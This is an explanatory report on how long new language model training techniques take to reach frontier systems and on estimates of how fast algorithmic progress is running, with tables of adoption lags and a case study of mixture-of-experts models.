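# How fast language model research reaches frontier systems, and whether the delay is shrinking

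## What does it mean for a research advance to reach the frontier?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large number of examples and can then answer questions, write code or work through longer tasks. Researchers in companies and universities keep finding better ways to train and run these models. Some of these improvements reach the most capable systems after a delay, and many never do. The length of that delay, and whether it is shrinking, affects forecasts of how soon more capable systems will appear.

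A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. An advance reaches the frontier when a developer uses it in a frontier model. Publishing the advance or getting a good result with it in a small model is not enough.

### The path from idea to release

An advance starts as an idea about some part of the training recipe, the full set of choices a developer makes when training a model. These choices include the architecture (how the network's layers compute), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the data, and the later rounds of training.

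Someone then tries the idea in a small model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually full account of this work by the team behind SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The team began with a proven design, changed one thing at a time and kept a change only if a test, called an ablation, showed that it helped. In the standard ablation, the team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens (word fragments), which took about a day and a half on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Each successful change became part of the baseline for the next test.

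Results from a small model are weak evidence about a large one, so researchers test promising changes at increasing scale. The rule of thumb at Hugging Face is that a change that hurts a small model is safe to discard, but one that helps still needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one. For the largest models, even the test model can be much smaller than the final one. The developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, ran some of their tests on a model with 3 billion.

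Changes that survive testing go into the recipe, and the developer starts the full training run. For SmolLM3, that run took 30 days on 384 GPUs, or about 276,000 GPU-hours. More than a hundred ablations, plus debugging, used another 161,000. Testing and debugging therefore took a large share of the compute, even though the team already had a working recipe from an earlier model.

The Allen Institute for AI published a similar breakdown by time in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. That figure leaves out most of the research, because the developers had already worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Neither Olmo 3 nor SmolLM3 is a frontier model, but their developers published the schedule, which frontier companies rarely do.

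Frontier runs are much bigger, and they have been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that the training time of frontier language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. At least one stage of the path from research to frontier systems has therefore become longer, which works against a shorter overall delay.

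After training a model, a company usually uses it internally before anyone else can. This period of internal use, testing and adjustment lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which people at Anthropic could use for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

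Internal use and testing do not come in a fixed order. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation (a check for harmful or unintended behaviour) before internal use could begin. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, asked whether external safety tests came before broad internal deployment, and the answers included before, after and partly before. Release can also be gradual, so a model may have several possible release dates. OpenAI offered Astra first to a limited set of organizations, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

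### Changes that need no new pretraining

How much of this path an advance has to travel depends on where in a model's life it applies.

Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. It took about 47 of Olmo 3's 56 days. A better architecture or pretraining optimizer can normally be adopted only in a new pretraining run, because it changes how the model learns its parameters.

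Post-training continues training from the saved parameters of a pretrained model. The developer may train on worked examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A new post-training method can therefore improve an existing model without repeating pretraining. After their first release, for example, Ettinger and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

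Other changes leave the model's parameters alone and apply only when it runs. A developer can give the model a better prompt or a web browser, wrap it in software that splits a task into steps, or have it produce many answers and pick one. Spending more time and money on answering is called inference-time scaling, which Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, describes as accepting slower and more expensive answers in exchange for greater accuracy. Developers can release changes like these as soon as they pass testing.

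The saving can be very large. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed improvements of both sorts and found that the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. That figure covers methods up to 2023 and is probably too low for current reinforcement learning. The 21-day Olmo extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, a little over a tenth of what the main pretraining phase used. Run-time methods also shift cost from training to each answer. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to each maths problem, which made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

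### Three delays on one timeline

Three intervals along the path have names:

- **Adoption lag** is the time from the first public description of a technique to the first leading model known to use it.
- **Catch-up lag** is the time until another developer's model matches the capability of a given frontier model.
- **Release delay** is the time from the end of a model's training to its availability outside the company.

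An invented example shows how they fit together. Laboratories A and B are imaginary, and the technique is a pretraining method.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | A university group publishes the method |
| 1 October 2024 | Laboratory A, after months of tests, starts a full run with it |
| 1 February 2025 | A finishes training and begins internal use |
| 1 May 2025 | A releases the model and says that it uses the method |
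| 1 September 2025 | Laboratory B finishes a model of equal capability |
| 1 November 2025 | B releases its model |

The adoption lag is 14 months, from the paper in March 2024 to A's release in May 2025. It ends at the release because outsiders can't tell before then that a leading model uses the method. The 14 months include A's three-month release delay, from February to May. The catch-up lag between A's release and B's is six months, so B's release comes 20 months after the paper. Adding all three delays would give 23 months because it would count February to May twice.

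The catch-up lag also depends on which dates are compared. It is six months between releases but seven months between the ends of training, because A held its model back for three months and B for two. Release dates therefore understate the lag when the company behind releases its model sooner after training than its rival does. Outsiders mostly have release dates to work with, so this distortion is hard to remove.

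Some of A's and B's work also overlaps. B could read the university's paper on the same day as A, and the two may have run their experiments in parallel for a year. If A had developed the method in secret, B might have had to wait for A's release to start. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that even a rival who understood a new method at once would still need a training run of, say, three months. A rival can save part of the effort through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

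The release delay is easy to confuse with the release interval, the time between successive model releases. A company could release a model every two months even if each one had a release delay of six months.

### Measuring an advance and measuring a model

Because dates don't measure how much an advance helps, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which computation would have to grow to match the benefit of a better method. Under Davidson and colleagues' definition, researchers first measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C, then measure it again with the new method added and C unchanged. They estimate the computation C′ that the old method would need to reach the higher score, and the gain is C′ divided by C.

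Suppose a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations scores 60% on a test, and the new method raises the score to 70%. If the old method would need 5 × 10^24 operations to score 70%, the gain is 5.

A real example from the same review is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, which took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. It then outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

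The size of a gain depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the method behind InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. Some gains are also scale-dependent, meaning that they change with the amount of training computation. Epoch AI cites the Transformer, the architecture that today's leading language models share, as an innovation worth more in larger training runs. Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation, and researchers call the cumulative effect of these improvements algorithmic progress.

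Measuring a catch-up lag requires a way to decide when one model matches another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a common choice. It combines results from 41 benchmarks (the count given in Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one score per model, and it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, even when some benchmarks are harder than others.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. Each model has a capability C (here a score, not computation), and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which governs how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. The expected score is

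1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The two benchmarks in Epoch's worked example both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, the expected score rises from 25% for a model at ECI 140 to 72% for one at 150. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, it rises only from 39% to 59%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone, without using models' release dates or training computation.

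Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and older scores can shift a little when new results come in. All scores except those two are uncertain, so they give a range of dates for when B caught up with A. Developers can also tune a model to the benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes these models look closer to the frontier than they are.

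### Why both ends are hard to date

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), the best-known attempt to trace techniques into large models, dated each innovation from the earliest publication that introduced it. For the ten largest publicly documented language models, it recorded an innovation as adopted if the model's own paper contained evidence of it. These rules are sensible, and it is hard to see what else an outsider could do, but they can't be used to date a method that a company keeps secret or to identify the methods adopted in a model whose recipe isn't public.

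Closed developers seldom publish their models' recipes, so when Hugging Face compared the recipes of leading models, it had to rely on families such as DeepSeek, Kimi and OLMo, whose developers do.

The recorded adoption lag can therefore be too short or too long. Suppose laboratory A had invented the method itself in May 2023 and described it only when it released the model in May 2025. The recorded lag would be zero, although A took two years to get from idea to release. Or suppose the university published in March 2024 as before, and a third company used the method in a leading model in December 2024 without telling anyone. The true lag would be nine months, but the recorded lag would still be 14. If that company had found the method on its own and released the model before March 2024, the true lag would be negative.

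This matters most for trends, because if companies become more secretive over the years, the recorded lag can grow or shrink while their actual practice stays the same.

### Faster research and faster absorption

People who say that AI research now reaches products faster may mean that research itself has sped up, with researchers finding more or bigger improvements each year. They may also mean that developers use a given improvement in a frontier model sooner after its discovery.

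The pace of research and the speed of its absorption into leading models can change independently. If researchers found ten useful methods in 2022 and twenty in 2025, and each still took 14 months to reach a leading model, research would have doubled its pace while absorption stayed the same. If they instead found ten every year while the lag fell from 14 months to seven, absorption would be twice as fast with no change in the pace of research.

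The two claims need different evidence. Compute-equivalent gains per year are evidence about the pace of research, while measuring absorption requires pairs of dates, which are hard to establish. A steeper rise in the ECI doesn't establish either claim, since developers can also raise it by using more computation with methods they already have. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), offers a way to detect a sudden acceleration in capabilities, but the acceleration could come from faster research, faster absorption or more computation.

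Faster research can even lengthen the delay before a method reaches frontier systems. Developers will not risk a full training run on a new method until they have tested it, and Epoch AI notes that AI companies already use most of their computation for experiments. If researchers propose methods faster than companies can test them, each method may wait longer to be tested.

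## How fast are language model training methods improving?

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. A rate of 3× a year means that, a year from now, a developer could match today's performance with a third of the training computation. Published estimates run from about 1.6× to 60× a year. Some of that spread is noise, but the estimates also measure different things, and part of what they measure may not come from new methods.

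### A trend fitted to published models

For many years researchers tested language models on the same few collections of text, so we can compare old models with newer ones. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered models' results on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. They could use about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, for which they knew the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word fragment.

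They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and its data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues added time to the formula by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data a fixed percentage more effective every year, so a billion parameters in 2020 reduce the loss more than a billion did in 2015. The percentages that best fit the test results are their estimate of algorithmic progress.

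Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of data (D), so efficiency gains in the two multiply. For example, if better methods halved the parameters needed for a given performance every 24 months and the data needed every 12, they would halve the computation needed every 8. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. The estimate covers only pretraining. They also found that growth in computation had contributed even more to performance than better methods had.

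### Estimates from benchmark scores

Text prediction is a poor yardstick for recent models, since much of their improvement comes from post-training that teaches them to solve tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore uses the capability scores behind the ECI, and relates them to training computation F:

C = k log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains by adding computation without changing the recipe, while b rises when methods or data improve. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Using that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

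Three families of four models each are too few to estimate k precisely. Estimating it from Llama 2 alone implies an improvement of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 alone implies 20×, which the researchers distrust. Across the families, estimates range from 1× to 50× a year. The researchers also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, and estimated 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

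*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It estimates how quickly the training computation needed to reach a capability falls after the first model has reached it. MIRI took a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, it listed the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their training computation over time. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. The median slope was a 16× reduction per year, and an average that gave more weight to the score levels MIRI trusted most was about 60×.

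The individual slopes ranged from 2.1× to about 30,000× a year, and the steepest covers less than seven months of releases. A critic argued in the comments on the post that later models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the computation from training to answering. Both effects would inflate the estimate. Overall, MIRI expected 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

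| Estimate | Measure of performance | What becomes cheaper | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting standard texts | Pretraining, on average, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks on one scale | Training at the capability frontier | About 6× |
| MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | Repeating a capability someone has already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

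Catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer who is catching up can distil an existing model and already knows the goal is reachable. A 60-fold fall in the cost of last year's capability is therefore weak evidence of how much advances in methods will improve next year's best model.

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 estimate and the Rosetta Stone paper, gave a personal best guess of 10× a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He also described a simple comparison that avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though both models were trained with the same amount of computation. The gap implies an improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

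Ho doubted that new algorithms could explain a rate as high as 10× a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would have to be about a million times as efficient, and Ho thought the two designs looked too similar for that.

### The problem with observational data

All these estimates rely on models that companies chose to train, and that choice can distort the results. Ho and colleagues' formula treats all models from the same year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some companies have better methods than others, and that a company decides how much computation to use after seeing how well its methods work.

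Whitfill simplified the formula to data alone and took logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year · t − β · ε

Here t is time, and ε is how much better a company's methods are than the average for their date. The rate of progress is β_year / β. A fit like Ho and colleagues' leaves out ε, so its effect ends up in the other terms. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the fit counts some of the gains from methods as gains from data and underestimates the rate of progress. It overestimates the rate if companies with better methods use less data because they need less.

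In Whitfill's simulation, the true rate of improvement in methods was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warned against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how much companies differ.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If the whole estimate shrank that much, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. Still, Anson Ho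 later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The Rosetta Stone method is less vulnerable to this problem because it estimates k from models that share a training recipe, but this restriction leaves it with very few models.

### Retraining the old designs

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing the methods and the computation themselves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this for 2012 to 2023, the period Ho and colleagues had studied. The earlier estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000× over those years, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced it.

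The researchers began with ablations on a small Transformer, varying components such as the optimizer and the method for tracking word order, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than 2×. Because the gains overlapped, the combined changes gave a 7.9× improvement over an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before the Transformer, rather than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate results.

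Some innovations were too hard to test at that size, so the researchers took figures from other papers. They counted about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word fragment, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways to split text into fragments. Including these, the total was still only about 76×, roughly 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the rest came from gains that depend on scale. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and compared how quickly each design improved with more computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An early-style Transformer, without four of the main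 changes made since 2017, improved with more computation at nearly the same rate as the modern version. Those changes therefore seem to help small and large models by about the same factor.

The other scale-dependent change was Chinchilla scaling, which corrected a rule of thumb for dividing computation between model size and data. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with more computation to use most of it for larger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results for small models but different results for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the new rule without running an experiment.

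They then extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers gave a gain of 352×, Chinchilla scaling 3.7× and everything else 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. The first two gains, which depend on scale, made up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which the researchers used because the gains multiply. The total was still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× estimate. The researchers suggested that better data, other untested innovations or errors in their slopes could explain the difference.

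### Growing computation can look like steady invention

This reconstruction suggests that some of the 3× a year may come from growth in computation rather than from new methods. Suppose a developer built the same kind of model every year, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and changed only the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. The developer's models would then gain about 63% in efficiency every year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2×.

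The rate therefore depends on which reference design researchers choose. A smooth trend since 2017 could mostly reflect the growing benefit of one architecture and one corrected rule as developers enlarged their training runs. If so, measured progress can continue for years after the last important technique has reached frontier models, and a rise in measured progress would not be evidence that new techniques are arriving sooner.

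Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility. They compared about 90 versions of their formula, including some whose slopes could change over time or between designs. The flexible versions fitted almost as well as the one they chose. Computation and publication date rose together too closely to separate the effects of scale and time confidently, even though researchers had trained models of similar size in different years.

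The reconstruction's own weakness is how far it extrapolates. In a review in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale at which the headline numbers apply. Over that range, a small error in a scaling exponent produces a large error in the result. A gain that rises 63% for every 4.1-fold increase in computation grows about 54-fold over five orders of magnitude. It would grow 20-fold if the exponent were a quarter smaller and 146-fold if it were a quarter larger.

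Gundlach and colleagues tested changes of that size, and the two innovations accounted for most of the gains each time. The 88% figure is less certain. An earlier version of the work, which MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes, put the share at 91% for 2025 computation levels. The LSTM baseline is also uncertain, because little research exists on how to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers. At 2017 computation levels, the Transformer's extrapolated advantage is 77×, somewhat above the 60× that Ho and colleagues attribute to it and another group's estimate of 20× to 50×.

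It seems safe to conclude that the Transformer helps large models more than small ones, and that this explains part of the measured trend. Any estimate of how much it explains at frontier scale is a guess extrapolated from very small models.

### How much comes from better data?

The formulas above don't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data accounts for most of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and spend billions of dollars on data.

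The newest experimental estimate, from September 2026, supports this view for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired open model recipes from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2025 (OLMo 2) with public datasets from the same years. They trained every combination with up to 10^19 operations and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better recipes a 3.7× gain.

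Switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separately measured gains would give 44×. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, combining improvements measured one at a time overstates the total gain.

Patel and Han gave several reasons why their rate is so far below 3×. They used models too small to benefit from scale-dependent methods, and they left out synthetic data and data written by experts. The relative contributions of data and recipes may also change with model size. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from careful filtering, while a large one can learn from almost everything and may perform worse if filtering leaves too little text. Patel and Han also think that much research on architectures and optimizers has kept very large training runs stable and affordable. A compute-equivalent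 gain measured on small models does not include that benefit.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was more sceptical. He divided progress into the core learning algorithm, longer inputs, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that he thought were hard to express as efficiency gains. He estimated that the core algorithm, excluding the Transformer itself and well-chosen training settings, had become less than 10× more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.

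As a check, Byrnes compared GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open project that matches it on a set of benchmarks for $73. He suggested that this roughly 600× reduction could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from tuning for hardware and 8× from data. These guesses show that his account is possible but don't rule out others. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly, could provide a finer breakdown.

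Byrnes wrote the essay quickly and said he had no experience training language models, and readers challenged him on several points. One listed methods in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer called Muon, which the reader estimated was worth about 2× on its own. A co-author of the study replied that these methods came after the period it covered, which ended in 2023. Another reader objected to treating reinforcement learning separately, arguing that a small model trained with it can match a much larger model trained without it. Davidson and colleagues' figures for post-training support this objection, at least on the tasks that the training targets. Byrnes's 10× is best read as a rough estimate for pretraining algorithms alone.

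Better data also makes adoption harder to measure. A company can improve its dataset every year without using any technique that an outsider could date. Efficiency would rise, but a record of adoption lags would not capture the improvement.

### Has progress become faster?

Capability at the frontier has been rising faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. The slower rate is based partly on scores from before 2023, which the latter report warns are very uncertain.

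*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied its detection method to real data and found a similar break, also in April 2024. The slope rose 1.95-fold, just short of the paper's twofold threshold. On artificial data with no acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average.

Progress also sped up on a different kind of measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI, growth in this length sped up by 40% in October 2024. The agreement between the two measures is useful because the ECI has no natural unit. *General capability*, an essay on such measures, notes that the distance between two ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does with IQ scores.

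Later readings of the ECI show no further increase in the rate of improvement. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

None of this shows that training methods are improving faster, because gains from better methods are hard to separate from gains from extra computation. On the Rosetta Stone paper's scale, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. If training computation grew 4.1-fold a year, then with the slope from Llama 2, extra computation accounts for about 0.28 units and better methods for 0.26. With the slope from Llama 3.1, computation accounts for about 0.17 and methods for 0.40. Both splits fit the total, but the first implies that methods improve 4× a year and the second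 20×. An acceleration in the total is just as hard to divide between computation and methods.

Reasoning models also complicate the trend, because their arrival was partly a one-time gain. Anson Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would. At the average slope, a tenfold increase adds about 0.39 units, or eight months of progress at the usual rate. A one-time gain would steepen any line fitted across that period, even if progress was equally fast before and after it.

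The acceleration probably involved more than a single jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Those three were best described by giving reasoning models a separate trend line, which began with a jump and then rose two to three times as steeply as the line for other models. But the steeper slope may be temporary. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training computation, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budgets. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending. However, Anson Ho observed in early 2026 that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thought better data was the most likely reason.

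The estimates rise from 3× a year for 2012 to 2023 to 16× or more for 2023 to 2025, but they measure different things, which could account for the whole increase. Applying one method to different periods is a fairer test, and MIRI did a limited version of this. With only models from July 2024 onwards, the median rate was about 17× a year instead of 16×, and the weighted average was about 71× instead of 57×. The two sets of models overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest a sharp increase between 2023 and 2025.

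People inside the companies may know more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that the rate was perhaps 4× a year, up from the 1.68× his team published in 2020. Byrnes suspects that such figures count some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use might fall from 60% to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company may record a 1.5× improvement in its methods, although an outsider has already counted the new chips as extra computation. Millidge credits data with most past progress but saw signs in 2025 that algorithms had begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024, through reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and the Muon optimizer.

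The most recent estimate covers only Anthropic, where progress had about doubled in speed, according to Globaia's summary of an assessment METR published in November 2026. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. The assessment's benchmark trend comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so it is also hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation.

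## How long do new techniques take to appear in leading models, and has that time shortened?

The table below gives the adoption lag for twelve techniques, which is how long it took a leading developer to start using each one. The yearly efficiency factors don't measure this lag.

The measured delay depends heavily on which models count as leading. Many frontier developers stopped publishing how they built their models around 2023, when OpenAI declined to reveal even the size of GPT-4. The table therefore uses models that were among the most capable of their time for which the developers had published a description of how they were built. PaLM, Google's largest language model of 2022, was clearly a frontier model, but most later entries are open-weight models that trailed the best closed ones. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek placed its own model about three to six months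 behind the frontier in reasoning. Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, came closer. It ranked fourth of 580 models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

Several of the techniques change attention, the operation a Transformer uses to relate each token to the tokens before it. Attention runs in many parallel copies, called heads, and stores a key and a value for every earlier token. These keys and values take up a lot of memory when the text is long.

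| Technique | What it does | First described | First leading model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | Sends each token through a few of many subnetworks | Jan 2017 | GLaM, Dec 2021 | 59 |
| Sparse attention | Lets a token look back at only some earlier tokens | Apr 2019 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 13 |
| SwiGLU | Lets one part of a layer's signal turn another part up or down | Feb 2020 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 26 |
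| Rotary position embeddings | Mark word order by rotating each token's vectors | Apr 2021 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 12 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention in blocks, with less traffic to slow memory | May 2022 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 | 9 |
| Grouped-query attention | Lets several heads share one set of keys and values | May 2023 | Llama 2, Jul 2023 | 2 |
| Direct preference optimization | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model | May 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Dec 2023 | 7 |
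| GRPO | Reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same question | Feb 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several coming tokens at once | Apr 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 8 |
| Hyper-connections | Carry several parallel streams of information between layers instead of one | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, Apr 2026 | 19 |
| Muon | Evens out an optimizer's updates across directions | Oct 2024 | Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | 9 |
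| Kimi Delta Attention | Replaces the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size | Oct 2025 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 9 |

Some of these start dates are debatable. For multi-token prediction, DeepSeek cites a paper from 2024 and another from January 2020 that trained a model to predict several tokens ahead. Counting from the older paper would make the lag 59 months instead of 8. For hyper-connections, DeepSeek found that the original version often made training unstable when many layers were stacked, so it used a constrained version that its own researchers had published about four months before the model came out. If the constrained version counts as a new technique, the lag is about 4 months instead of 19.

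Cottier and colleagues had the same difficulty tracing innovations to their sources. For pre-normalization, which rescales signals before each part of a layer instead of after it, they found several candidate papers and chose the earliest one that applied it to Transformers. They left out weight decay, which slightly shrinks parameters during training, because it could be traced as far back as a statistical method much older than language models.

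### Mixture-of-experts, a slow case

In an ordinary "dense" Transformer, every token passes through all of the network's layers in full. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of a layer with many separate subnetworks, the experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the experts and x is the token's vector, the layer computes

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x),

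where the sum covers only the chosen experts and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives each one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without making each token much more expensive.

The basic idea behind mixture-of-experts models dates from 1991. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google described a sparse version for large language models and built one with up to 137 billion parameters, placing the experts between LSTM layers. The Transformer came out five months later, so Google's researchers had to adapt the technique to a new architecture. Their GShard model of June 2020 had 600 billion parameters but only translated text. In January 2021 William Fedus and colleagues, also at Google, introduced the Switch Transformer, which simplified the routing by sending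 each token to a single expert. They blamed the technique's slow spread on complexity, communication costs and unstable training. GLaM followed in December 2021. By Google's account, it beat GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks and took about a third as much energy to train.

The table's count ends there, but mixture-of-experts was far from standard. Four months after GLaM, Google released PaLM as a dense model. Google confirmed in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro used mixture-of-experts, seven years after the paper by Shazeer and colleagues. That July, Meta still chose a dense design for Llama 3.1 405B because it wanted stable training. Mixture-of-experts became the normal choice among leading models with published recipes only in 2025.

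Engineering and hardware problems, rather than a lack of knowledge, delayed the technique. Google had invented it and then went back to dense models itself. DeepSeek's recent work illustrates these problems well.

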